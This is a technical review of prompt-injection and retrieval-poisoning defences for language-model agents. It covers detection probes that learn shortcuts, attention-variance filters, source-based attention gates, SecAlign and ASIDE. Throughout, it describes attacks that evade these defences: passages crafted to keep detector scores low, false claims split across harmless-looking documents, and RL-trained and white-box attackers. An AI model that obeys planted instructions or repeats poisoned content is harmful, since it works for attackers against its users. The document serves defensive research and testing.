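*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) shows how easily this happens. Kale and Vishwanath collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs for each of six open models. In the usual test, a probe has to distinguish moments when an agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same attacked runs. A simple classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91–0.98 on this test without looking inside the model, using only seven numbers that described the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. Position alone gave 0.80–0.86 in applications that the classifier had seen during training.

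They then tested the probes on harmless cases that shared these features. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" is a harmless notice formatted like an attack. They also planted ordinary instructions to human readers, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. They trained a second probe with clean twins and look-alikes among its harmless examples. The table gives median results across the six models, in applications that both probes had seen during training.

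| | Standard probe | Probe trained with twins and look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless look-alikes flagged | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90% | 33% |
| Successful attacks flagged | 79% | 95% |

The first three rows use the default threshold, and the last uses a stricter one, set to flag 1% of normal tool results. Most of the improvement in that row came from a better classifier, which caught 91% even with the standard training data. The new data mainly reduced false alarms.

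The benefit carried over only partly to new applications. The improved probe flagged 6% of clean twins and caught 82% of successful attacks, close to the standard probe's 80%. But at the default threshold it caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe. When Kale and Vishwanath set a strict threshold using the new application's own normal traffic, the standard probe caught 87% of successful attacks and the improved probe caught 74%. A strict threshold can hide much of the shortcut because most clean twins score below it.

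The new probe also still relied partly on the formatting shortcut. Its training data included harmless look-alikes in only one attack format. When the researchers put harmless notices in two other formats, the probe flagged 49% of them in applications from its training data. Training data needs harmless examples in every format that the attacks use.

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found similar shortcuts in a model that operates a computer from screenshots. Their probe detected malicious banners with an AUROC of 0.998. But it couldn't reliably distinguish them from gibberish banners with the same size, position and font, so it may have learned little more than that a banner was present. For injections in text, four numbers about each step were enough to detect them with an AUROC of 1.000, higher than the probe's. One of these numbers was the difference in length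 from a clean copy of the same prompt. A deployed detector wouldn't have that copy, so the perfect score shows a flaw in the test rather than a practical way to detect injections. The study used one model and 20 test runs, too few to rule out a moderate ability to detect malicious content.

### What a gated control inherits from its detector

A gated control can stop only the attacks that its detector flags. Let $p$ be the attack success rate with the control off, $r$ the share of those successful attacks that the detector flags, and $e$ the share of flagged attacks that the control then stops. If the control never turns a failed attack into a success, the remaining success rate is

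$$p(1 - re)$$

Suppose 40% of attacks succeed without the control, and the control stops 90% of the attacks it acts on. If the control is always on, 4% of attacks succeed. If it turns on only when the detector flags an attack, and the detector flags 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, as the improved probe did in familiar applications, 5.8% succeed. If the detector flags 79%, as the standard probe did, 11.6% succeed. These calculations assume that the control would work equally well on the attacks the detector misses.

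AUROC can't take the place of $r$ in this formula. The tester has to choose a threshold and count how many successful attacks score above it. Flagged attacks that would have failed anyway shouldn't count towards $r$, or a detector like PIShield will look more protective than it is.

Engineers usually add a gate so that the control doesn't interfere with ordinary work, so false alarms reduce the gate's benefit. A detector that flags 80% of clean pages would leave the control on for most of them. The control would then interfere nearly as much as a permanent one while giving less protection. A detector that reacts to formatting would also let a page's author turn the control on with harmless text.

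The control can also disturb the signal its detector measures. In the earlier example, the privacy rule received 0.20 of the attention on a clean page. On the hostile page, it had a weight of 1 against 12 for all other text, a share of about 0.08. A detector that flags any share below 0.15 would catch the hostile page. With a fourfold boost on, the weights would be 4 and 12, so the rule's share would be 0.25 and the detector would miss the hostile page. The engineers would need to run the detector with the boost off or set a new threshold for the boosted model.

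Timing limits which controls a detector can trigger. Attention Tracker and the probes from Kale and Vishwanath take their readings just before the model begins its reply. An attention boost could still start at that point. But the model has already processed the tool result, so the software would have to process that text again to apply a control that edits its activations.

An adaptive attacker can defeat a gated control by keeping the detector's score low or by writing an attack that works even after the control switches on. Neither of the main detector comparisons tested such an attacker. Gupta and Tembey strengthened some attacks against the models, but without using any detector's scores, and Kale and Vishwanath left adaptive attacks to future work. The detectors may therefore catch fewer attacks than reported when the attacker can practise against a copy of the system.

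A tester can find out which part failed by running each hostile page with the control off, with it forced on, and with the detector left to trigger it. If an attack fails when the control is forced on but succeeds when the detector has to trigger it, the fault is in the detector. If the attack succeeds in both cases, a better detector won't help.

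## Testing with poisoned retrieval

A poisoned document can mislead a model without containing any instructions. Suppose an employee asks the company's AI sales assistant for the largest discount allowed. The real limit is 10%, but a poisoned page in the company's document collection lists it as 40%. A control against planted instructions may not stop the assistant from repeating the false figure, because the page contains no instructions.

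*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attack's success can depend on the defense. The team ran two older attacks, each planting one document per question, against a filter that uses a language model to reject suspicious documents. The assistant was Qwen3-8B, and the questions came from HotpotQA, where many answers depend on facts from several passages. Planted instructions produced the attacker's answer 27.6% of the time, and planted false claims 74.0%. When the team replaced the filter with a reranker (a second model that re-sorts retrieved documents by relevance), the rates were 72.0% and 77.5%. Instructions were therefore nearly as strong an attack as false claims, but the filter was better at catching them.

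### Steering a model to believe its documents

Developers sometimes want a model to rely more on retrieved documents. Retrieval is useful partly because a document can correct what the model learned in training, but models often answer from memory anyway. Faithfulness steering adds a vector that makes the model rely on the supplied text when it conflicts with that training.

Goyal and Daumé tested it on the same four models and with the same five methods they had used for their over-refusal vectors. They paired questions with altered passages. For example, Arkansas won the 1994 US college basketball championship, but the altered passage says that Duke did. They used 256 training examples to look for a direction that leads towards "Duke" and away from "Arkansas".

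The five methods find that direction differently. One takes the average difference between the two sets of activations, and another uses the weights of a linear classifier trained to tell them apart. A third trains the vector directly to make the wanted answers more likely, and a fourth, ReFT-r1, combines this training with a classifier. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, also computes a direction for behaviour that should stay the same, removes the overlap between the two directions from the steering direction, and erases the rest of the steering direction from the model's activations. The training examples for the other four methods included questions with no passage, paired with the original answers, to protect the model's memory.

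Goyal and Daumé use "specificity" for the degree to which steering changes only what it is meant to change, and they measure three kinds. General specificity covers fluency, general knowledge and maths. Control specificity is whether the model still answers correctly from memory without a passage. Robust specificity is whether it still answers correctly from memory when given a distracting passage. Each test used 500 questions. The ranges below cover the five methods and give changes in percentage points.

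| Model | Gives the altered passage's answer, unsteered | Change with steering | Correct with no passage, unsteered | Change with steering | Correct with a distracting passage, unsteered | Change with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | +17 to +22 | 49% | −6 to +3 | 46% | −25 to −21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55% | +21 to +27 | 42% | −3 to +5 | 25% | −24 to −17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% | +8 to +15 | 32% | −7 to 0 | 22% | −18 to −14 |
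| Gemma 2 2B | 55% | +8 to +14 | 18% | −4 to +2 | 14% | −13 to −10 |

Steering worked in every case and did little harm when there was no passage. Scores for general knowledge and maths moved by 9 points or less, except that the directly trained vector lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by 27 points on knowledge and 17 on maths. With a distracting passage, all 20 combinations lost accuracy. The worst was ReFT-r1 on Qwen, where accuracy fell from 25% to 1%.

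Goyal and Daumé wrote these distracting passages by hand to be on topic but irrelevant. For the basketball question, they wrote that Kentucky won in 1996, which is true but doesn't help answer it. The passages were not poisoned, since no attacker chose the words and the basketball passage gave no false answer.

The scoring also doesn't distinguish a misled model from one that declines to answer. It counts only answers that match the original one, so "Kentucky" and "the passage doesn't say" are equally wrong. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) shows that this distinction can matter a great deal. Llama 3.1 8B answered 83.7% of a set of questions correctly with no passages. When it was told to answer only from the context and given three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. Goyal and Daumé's steered models may have been misled, or they may have stopped using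 their memory, which a company would much prefer.

The columns that measure success give better evidence about poisoning. The Duke passage is false, so a model that repeats it does what a poisoner would want. Steering raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B did this from 35% to between 52% and 57%. Goyal and Daumé count the increase as the method's benefit, and it would be one if the passage contained genuinely newer information. But a real policy change and a forged one can use the same words, so a model that sees only one passage cannot tell them apart, however strong the steering. It needs other passages to compare or a reliable record of the source.

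### Looking for a passage with too much influence

In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) built a defence that compares passages. They argue that if one poisoned passage among ten decides the answer, it must influence the model more than the benign ones do. They use attention as a rough measure of influence but don't claim that it shows causation.

Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention from token $i$ of the answer to token $j$ of the context, averaged over every head and layer. The score of passage $t$ is

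$$S_t=\sum_i\sum_{j\in \mathrm{top}(t)}A_{ij},\qquad n_t=\frac{S_t}{\sum_u S_u}$$

where $\mathrm{top}(t)$ is the passage's five or ten most attended tokens, or all of them. Counting only a few stops a long passage from scoring highly just because it is long. The normalised passage attention score, $n_t$, is the passage's share of the total. The defence then takes the variance of these shares, which is the average squared distance from the mean.

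With five passages the mean is always 0.2. If each has a share of exactly 0.2, the variance is 0. If one has 0.6 and the other four have 0.1, the variance is

$$\frac{(0.6-0.2)^2+4\,(0.1-0.2)^2}{5}=\frac{0.16+0.04}{5}=0.04$$

When the variance is above a threshold, the filter removes the passage with the highest share and recalculates. It stops when the variance is low enough, or when it has removed as many passages as the defender thinks an attacker could have planted. Choudhary and colleagues set the threshold at one standard deviation above the average variance for clean passages. They write shares as percentages, so the variance of 0.04 above becomes 400, and their threshold for ten passages is 26.2. If nine of the passages have equal shares, the variance exceeds the threshold once the tenth has about a quarter of the total, or two and a half times an even share.

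The filter reads attention without changing it, so it isn't itself an internal control. Like other attention-based detectors, it may need a new threshold when an attention boost is on.

In the main tests, one of the ten passages was poisoned. When it contained false claims, five models gave the attacker's answer to multiple-choice news questions 22.3% of the time on average. With the filter (counting all tokens), this fell to 8.0%, and accuracy rose from 44.6% to 52.1%. An earlier defence, Certified Robust RAG, did about as well: the models gave the attacker's answer 4.8% of the time and were 53.0% accurate. It has the model answer from each passage separately and keeps only keywords that recur in enough of the answers. Choudhary and colleagues report accuracy up to 20 points higher than earlier defences, but the largest gain was for planted instructions on Mistral 7B. Their averages also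 use the best of three token settings in each case. Using one setting throughout removes most of the filter's lead on the multiple-choice news questions.

The filter's advantage is larger on questions that need several passages. Certified Robust RAG fails on many of these because no single passage contains the answer.

### When an honest passage looks poisoned

Attention shares of 0.6 and 0.1 don't show whether the dominant passage is false. If the retriever finds the real discount policy and four pages about other sales matters, the assistant should attend mostly to the policy. The filter would compute a variance of 0.04 and discard it.

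Choudhary and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that most of the passages are honest, that the honest ones agree, and that at least two of them support the correct answer. On clean sets of passages, the filter still removed something 24% of the time on average, ranging from 9% to 36%. That does little harm with news, where other passages usually repeat the answer, but a company's collection may hold only one copy of a discount policy or a customer's contract.

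More poisoned passages make the signal weaker. Suppose each honest passage keeps a share of 0.1 and the poisoned ones divide the rest equally:

| Poisoned passages out of five | Share of each | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0 |

An attacker who fills the whole context produces the same variance as perfect agreement among honest sources.

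Unlike the variance filter, which does worst when a single honest passage has the answer, a detector called TRACE does worst when many do. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how TRACE looks for influential words that recur across passages. This suits attacks that plant several documents with the same false answer, but honest documents also repeat the same answer when they agree. TRACE raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions, and on 39% of questions where at least three honest passages supported the answer. The second figure comes from only 17 questions on three models, but it makes sense that false alarms would be more frequent when honest passages agree.

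Attackers can also target the signal directly. Choudhary and colleagues searched for poisoned passages that would produce the false answer while keeping the variance low. These passages succeeded against the filter 22% of the time on average and 35% at most. The highest rate is 7 out of 20 questions, so the true rate could be from about 18% to 57%. The search required full access to the model and the other passages, and took about two to five hours per question.

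*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gets past the filter without access to the model's internals. It splits a false claim across passages that each look harmless. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the attack succeeded 72.3% of the time with the filter on, compared with at most 16.7% for earlier attacks. Larger models, which are better at combining facts, were more vulnerable. As a remedy, the team proposes isolating documents from one another. A tester should check how this affects legitimate questions that require several passages, since Certified Robust RAG failed on those.

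*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) uses a more direct defence, sparse attention, in which tokens attend to only part of the context. Sparse attention changes the model's computation, so it needs the same tests as any other internal control.

### Poisoning since PoisonedRAG

PoisonedRAG is now too easy a test to use alone. Like several later attacks, it puts the user's question into the planted document so that the retriever selects that document. Jung and colleagues wrote a simple filter that removes documents containing the question, and success rates for all the older attacks fell below 12%.

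Their own attack, CamoDocs, leaves the question out of the planted documents and mixes the false content with ordinary text. With ten planted documents per HotpotQA question, it beat the same filter 75.5% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 72.2% on Claude Haiku 4.5, small commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with 9.2% and 1.9% for PoisonedRAG. Over seven defences, CamoDocs averaged 61.8% and 55.1%. But on Qwen3-8B with MS MARCO, another set of search queries, it averaged 25.0% and PoisonedRAG 45.4%, so the newer attack can't simply replace the older one in a test.

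Rerankers show a similar pattern. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary reranker cut PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions from 72.6% to 34.8%, even though it had not been trained on attacks. Accuracy on clean questions rose by 4 points. But the paper's new attack, designed with rerankers in mind, succeeded 72.2% of the time, or 63.0% when the attacker had no access to the reranker. It succeeded 58.6% of the time with one planted document instead of five.

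Jung and colleagues found reranking much less useful, with PoisonedRAG succeeding more than 60% of the time on HotpotQA. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues added the user's question to every candidate document before reranking, which removes the advantage of a planted document that already contains it. Yang and colleagues also planted half as many documents. Knowing only that a system uses a reranker is therefore not enough to predict how well the defence will work.

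Other defences reduce poisoning by throwing documents away. TrustRAG removes documents that cluster suspiciously or conflict with the model's own knowledge, and it was the strongest defence against CamoDocs. Jung and colleagues measured its cost on Llama 3.1 8B with no attack present:

| Accuracy on clean questions | HotpotQA | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 49.1% | 29.1% |
| With TrustRAG | 43.7% | 5.8% |
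| No documents at all | 37.2% | 3.3% |
| Documents TrustRAG removed | 12.8% | 91.5% |

NeoQA asks about fictional events, so the model can't know the answers from training. In this test, TrustRAG discarded nearly all the retrieved documents, and the model did little better than with none. The CamoDocs attack still succeeded 23.3% of the time. Discarding documents does much less visible damage on HotpotQA, because the model already knows many of the answers. Questions about a company's discount policy are much more like NeoQA's.

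The better defences can also be slow. Yang and colleagues needed 3.4 minutes to answer 100 questions with no defence, 16.8 minutes with TrustRAG and 25.3 minutes with RobustRAG (also called Certified Robust RAG).

### A recipe for the test

An attacker may also alter documents after retrieval, for instance by getting into the cache that holds them. Fasolino studied this case, which separates how a model handles false evidence from whether the retriever finds it. Each question came with three passages. Of the questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly from clean passages, it then got 0.4% wrong with no passage altered, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

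Many of these failures were refusals. With three altered passages, the model declined to commit to an answer in 62.9% of runs and repeated a planted falsehood in only 15.2%. The two can overlap, because more than half of the answers that repeated a falsehood also said that the context was insufficient. An accuracy score alone would not distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones, so a tester should record whether each answer is correct, whether it gives the attacker's claim, and whether it declines to commit.

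To test a control, the tester can place five passages directly in the context and vary how many are poisoned and how many contain the true answer. On-topic passages without an answer fill the remaining places. Keeping the total at five, with passages of similar length, prevents context length from affecting the result.

| Poisoned | With the true answer | Filler | Question for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
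| 0 | 3 | 2 | Does the control or filter react to honest agreement? |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | Does it discard or ignore a lone honest passage? |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | Does the assistant admit that it doesn't know? |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Can one false passage outweigh three true ones? |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Does the assistant report the disagreement? |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | Does it repeat an unopposed falsehood? |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Does a planted majority win? |
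| 3 | 0 | 2 | Does repetition add to the effect of an unopposed falsehood? |

The tester runs every row with the control on and off, and shuffles the passages. In the one-against-one row, no defence can tell from the text alone which figure is correct, so the best answer reports both.

The questions should cover some facts that the model knows and some invented ones. The test should also include true passages that contradict the model's memory, or else a control that ignores every document would look safe. With invented facts, the tester can swap which of two passages is true, so that "10%" is correct in half the cases and "40%" in the other half. A control then can't score well by reacting to the style of the false passages.

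It also helps to check that the passages were altered as intended. A programming error in Fasolino's first version of the experiment put one altered passage into the supposedly clean baseline. In the corrected version, the rule for changing numbers altered all three passages in only 6% of the cases that called for it, because many passages contained no suitable number. The study used 37 different questions, and the 72.0% figure has a 95% range of 51.5% to 92.0%. Adding questions would narrow that range more than rerunning the same ones.

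Tests should use several styles of poison, because the most effective one can differ between models. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested a single short passage that names the correct answer and denies it, alongside four earlier attacks, on eight models. No attack was strongest on all of them. A reasonable minimum is a plain false claim, a claim that denies the truth, and a claim split across passages, followed by an adaptive attack on the control itself. The tester should then repeat the most damaging cases with the real retriever to see which planted documents it selects.

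Faithfulness steering is meant to make the assistant trust the retrieved documents, so some increase in repeating unopposed falsehoods is expected. The more important row is the one with one poisoned passage and three true ones. If steering also makes the assistant follow the false passage over the true ones, the engineers should reduce the steering strength or leave the control off.

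## Gating attention by the source of the text

The software that fetches a page can identify its source, even when the page's wording doesn't show whether the model should trust it. Heads of Security, a defence by Shilov and colleagues, uses the source to control attention. It changes how much information each attention head can take from any text that an outsider may have written, whether or not the text shows signs of an attack.

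### How the gates work

Before the model runs, the serving software labels every token as trusted, untrusted or template. The system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own output are trusted. Tool results are untrusted, and the tags that structure the conversation are template.

Each head has a separate gate for every pair of labels, because the effect depends both on which text is doing the reading and on which text it reads. With three labels, that makes nine gates per head. If $c_i$ is the label of the reading position and $c_j$ the label of token $j$, the attention logit becomes

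$$\frac{\langle q_i, k_j\rangle}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \log\sigma(g_{c_i,c_j})$$

Here $g$ is a number that the head learns in training, and $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ turns it into a gate between 0 and 1. Adding $\log\sigma(g)$ to the logit multiplies the token's unnormalised weight by $\sigma(g)$, so a gate near 0 almost hides the token.

Suppose the head from the first worked example has learned a gate of 0.9 for trusted text and 0.09 for untrusted text, and the web page now contains a planted token that matches the query as well as the privacy rule does.

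| Token from | Weight before | Share before | Gate | Weight after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy rule | 7.39 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 6.65 | 0.68 |
| Request | 2.72 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 2.45 | 0.25 |
| Web page, ordinary text | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Web page, planted text | 7.39 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The head's output rises from −0.05 to 0.60, close to the 0.58 it gave on the clean page.

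Gates of 0.5 and 0.05 would produce the same shares, because only the ratio matters. If every token has the same gate $\sigma$, it cancels:

$$\frac{\sigma e^{\ell_j}}{\sum_k \sigma e^{\ell_k}} = \frac{e^{\ell_j}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k}}$$

where $\ell_j$ is the original logit of token $j$. All the gates start training at the same value, 0.73, so the gated model begins as an exact copy of the original. For the same reason, the gates have no effect on text that all carries one label. Real prompts also contain template tokens, however, so the gates can slightly change how the model handles a fully trusted conversation.

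Shilov and colleagues trained only the gates and froze all the original weights. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, with nine gates per head, for a total of 46,080 gates. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers of 64 heads, with 12 gates per head, for a total of 18,432. It needs more gates per head because its heads can also give attention to a "sink", a built-in slot that passes nothing on. The training examples are ordinary requests with an unrelated instruction planted in the accompanying data. Each example includes a preferred answer that does what the user asked and a rejected answer that follows the planted instruction. The GPT-OSS gates needed about 16,400 such examples.

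### Why each head needs its own gate

Within one head, these gates act like a constant boost. In the example, they give trusted text a tenfold advantage, so an outsider needs ten times as much attention weight to dilute the rule. But a page can't get the boost by copying a marker or sounding like an instruction, because its label comes from outside the model. Each head also learns its own ratio, so a head that helps the model follow instructions can reduce its attention to the page while another still draws facts from it for the summary.

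Shilov and colleagues tested whether a cruder method would be enough. They replaced the learned gates in GPT-OSS-20B with a single fixed setting for untrusted text in every head and measured the results on AgentDojo.

| Gates | Untrusted weight relative to trusted | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 53.6% | 23.8% |
| Same in every head | 0.24 | 60.8% | 11.1% |
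| Same in every head | 0.09 | 50.8% | 1.5% |
| Same in every head | 0.04 | 22.6% | below 0.4% |
| Learned for each head | varies | 59.6% | 1.1% |

The uniform setting could match the learned gates on security or on usefulness, but not on both. Results on AgentDyn were similar. Because the uniform setting involved no training, the comparison doesn't show how much of the learned gates' advantage comes from differences between heads and how much comes from training.

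In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) chose the opposite design. All heads and layers share one small table of attention penalties, and they fine-tuned the rest of the model to work with it. On three test sets unlike the training data, injections succeeded at most 0.05% of the time across four models. With the penalties switched off, success rose to between 12% and 98%. A shared penalty can therefore be very effective once the model has adapted to it.

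In the training data and the matching test set, Zhang and colleagues labelled only the injected words as untrusted and treated the document around them as permitted. A company can't label a web page that way unless it already knows which words are the attack. They acknowledge that their method suppresses legitimate text just as heavily when it has the untrusted label, so an assistant built this way might resist an attack in a web page by ignoring most of the page.

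### SecAlign and ASIDE

Shilov and colleagues compared their gates with two other defences that need to know which text is untrusted. *SecAlign*, which *SecAlign* (2024) introduced, teaches the distinction by fine-tuning. In one example, the user wants a recipe for the dish named in the data, which is an omelette, and the data also contains a question about the history of yoga. Training makes the recipe more likely and an answer about yoga less likely. The loss for each pair is

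$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers widens. The gates use the same kind of loss and similar data, but SecAlign adjusts 349 million numbers in Llama 3.3 70B where the gates adjust 46,080.

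That freedom lets a model learn the wrong rule, such as ignoring whichever instruction comes last. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that the original recipe taught the model this rule by always putting the injection at the end of the data. In an agent, the last instruction may be the user's request. Putting about half of the injections at the start instead raised the share of AgentDojo tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed from 15.5% to 84.5%. They also trained the model on its own answers, to avoid teaching it another model's style. Shilov and colleagues used this improved recipe, so the SecAlign results below are for that version.

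*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the input vectors of untrusted tokens. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The new vector has the same length as the old one but is at right angles to it. The model then learns to use the two versions during ordinary instruction training, which includes no attacks.

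Across six models, ASIDE reduced the average success rate of one set of text injections from 14.7% to 4.9%. To test whether the rotation was responsible, Zverev and colleagues gave the injected words their unrotated vectors and changed nothing else. The model then followed the injection almost twice as often.

The original tests of ASIDE covered only single exchanges, and the method transferred badly to agents. Shilov and colleagues tried eight versions of ASIDE on GPT-OSS-20B, and none completed more than 11% of AgentDojo tasks, even without an attack. The training data alone doesn't explain the low scores. In one comparison, the model completed 64% of tasks after fine-tuning without ASIDE's rotation and 8% after similar fine-tuning with it. Training examples that include tool calls might help, but for now ASIDE isn't a practical choice for this kind of agent.

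### Attackers that learn from the defence

Fixed attacks from InjecAgent never succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B in the main test, with or without a defence. Shilov and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small language model as a black-box attacker. It rewrote the attacker's goals and earned a reward when the target called the attacker's tool. They trained separate attackers against different targets, then tried them all on 100 new goals. The table gives the highest success rate any attacker achieved.

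| Model | Undefended | SecAlign | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

With 100 goals, a rate of 10% has a 95% range of about 6–17%, so chance can't explain the gap. But an attacker might be able to do better than this. The attacker trained against the gated GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in only 3% of its training attempts, so it had little to learn from. The one trained against SecAlign did better against the gates.

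The result also depends on how much the model reasons before it acts. The figures above are for medium reasoning effort. At low effort, an attacker trained against the gated model had more successes to learn from and succeeded on 36% of the new goals. The highest rates at low effort were 100% with no defence and 82% with SecAlign. The gates still helped most, but a company that reduced reasoning effort to save money would get much less protection than the 10% figure suggests.

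SecAlign's 85% looks surprising because Chen and colleagues reported that fixed InjecAgent attacks succeeded only 0.5% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version. When Shilov and colleagues reproduced that test format on their 100 cases, SecAlign gave unusable outputs in 90–95% of them, and the test counted these as failed attacks. With the model's normal tool-call format, the fixed attacks succeeded 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues say their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

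In the white-box test, the attacker had access to the model's weights and gates. The attack searched for 120 tokens to add to each injection, and an AI agent improved the search over 50 rounds against the gated GPT-OSS-20B. The table shows the number of computing operations needed to break half of the cases.

| Test set | Undefended or SecAlign | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2.2–2.3 × 10¹⁶ | about 6 × 10¹⁶ |
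| InjecAgent | 0.85–0.95 × 10¹⁶ | 3.0 × 10¹⁶ |

The gates roughly tripled the compute the attack needed, to 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, but one modern data-centre chip can do that many in minutes. With the full budget of 10¹⁷ operations, the attack broke 90% of the gated InjecAgent cases, compared with 95% of the undefended ones and all of those with SecAlign. The same kind of search had broken only 2% of the gated cases before the AI agent improved it, so a tester who had stopped there would have badly overestimated the defence.

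The white-box attack on Llama 3.3 70B took so much compute that the team ran only 20 cases. It succeeded in 12 without a defence, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with the gates, which is too small a difference to rank the two defences on so few cases. The team also didn't compare the gates with *SecPO* (2026), a newer fine-tuning method that trains on injections refined by an attacker model during training, so the gap between gates and the best available fine-tuning may be smaller than these results suggest.

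### Examples and longer conversations

SecAlign and ASIDE were tested on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, with every token marked as trusted. Both did well without examples but often failed with few-shot prompts, which give the model some solved examples before the real question.

| Model and defence | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, undefended | 72.0% | 68.3% |
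| GPT-OSS-20B, SecAlign | 71.6% | 59.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, ASIDE | 71.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, gates | 72.3% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, undefended | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, SecAlign | 68.6% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, gates | 67.9% | 54.8% |

The SecAlign version of Llama often answered one of the examples instead of the question. It scored 2% on school maths problems with a single example. Chen and colleagues had found almost no loss on few-shot tests, but they put each example in a separate turn of the conversation. When Shilov and colleagues did the same, SecAlign's MMLU-Pro score recovered to 54.0%. Whether a tester finds a large loss can therefore depend on how the examples are formatted.

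SecAlign also performed poorly in longer conversations. The team gave Llama 100 conversations, each with three unrelated requests, one of which came with untrusted data. The undefended model completed 97–100% of the requests at every turn, and the gated model completed almost as many. With SecAlign, the model completed only 43% of second-turn requests when the data arrived on that turn. In one conversation, the model answered a question about Thai food and was then asked how to make chocolate chip cookies. It explained how to make pad thai instead, and returned to that recipe when the user asked about something else.

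Shilov and colleagues attribute these failures to broad fine-tuning on narrow data, in which every example was a single exchange. Training the gates on similar data did not produce the same failures, perhaps because gates can only redistribute attention. More varied examples might also fix SecAlign, so the comparison favours gates mainly for a developer with limited training data.

### What the gates learn

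For each head, the team measured how far the gates shift a trusted position's attention away from untrusted text:

$$\Delta = \log\sigma(g_{\text{trusted, trusted}}) - \log\sigma(g_{\text{trusted, untrusted}})$$

The first label in each pair belongs to the reading position. In the worked example, $\Delta$ is $\log(0.9/0.09)$, or 2.3. Most heads in both models had positive values, meaning that they shifted attention away from untrusted text, but a minority shifted attention towards it. In Llama, the largest shifts were around layers 15–40 and near the end of the model. Role probes on GPT-OSS-20B also showed that the gates made tool results look more like tool results and injected commands less like the user's words.

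Shilov and colleagues suspected that the heads that shift attention towards untrusted text help the model notice attacks. To test this, they asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails from LLMail-Inject and flag any injected instructions. They then switched off the gates in one group of heads at a time.

| Gates switched on | Obeyed the injection and sent an email | Flagged the injection |
|---|---|---|
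| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Only in heads that turn away | 0.31% | 3.60% |
| Only in heads that turn towards | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

The result supports their suspicion. It also suggests that the full set of gates may not be the best one to use, since the gates that turn towards untrusted text reduced harmful emails just as much on their own and flagged nine times as many attacks. But these attacks rarely worked even without a defence, so the test gives little evidence about which gates would work against a stronger attacker.

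### Resisting an attack without reporting it

With every gate switched on, the model obeyed fewer injections but also reported fewer of them. SecAlign also reduces reporting. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B, with and without SecAlign, about 4,300 emails containing injections and asked for a summary and a security alert about anything suspicious. Neither version sent an email for the attacker, but the ordinary model flagged 89.8% of the injections and the SecAlign version flagged 54.6%.

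When an agent doesn't mention an injected instruction, it is hard to tell why the attack failed. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent that rejects an instruction as illegitimate from one that ignores it because it doesn't fit the current task. The second agent may obey the same instruction during another task. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-5 read a page containing an injection several times and never mentioned it, then followed a different version on another task. In the same tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7 told the user about a suspicious page and finished as much of the work as it could, although it had followed another injection.

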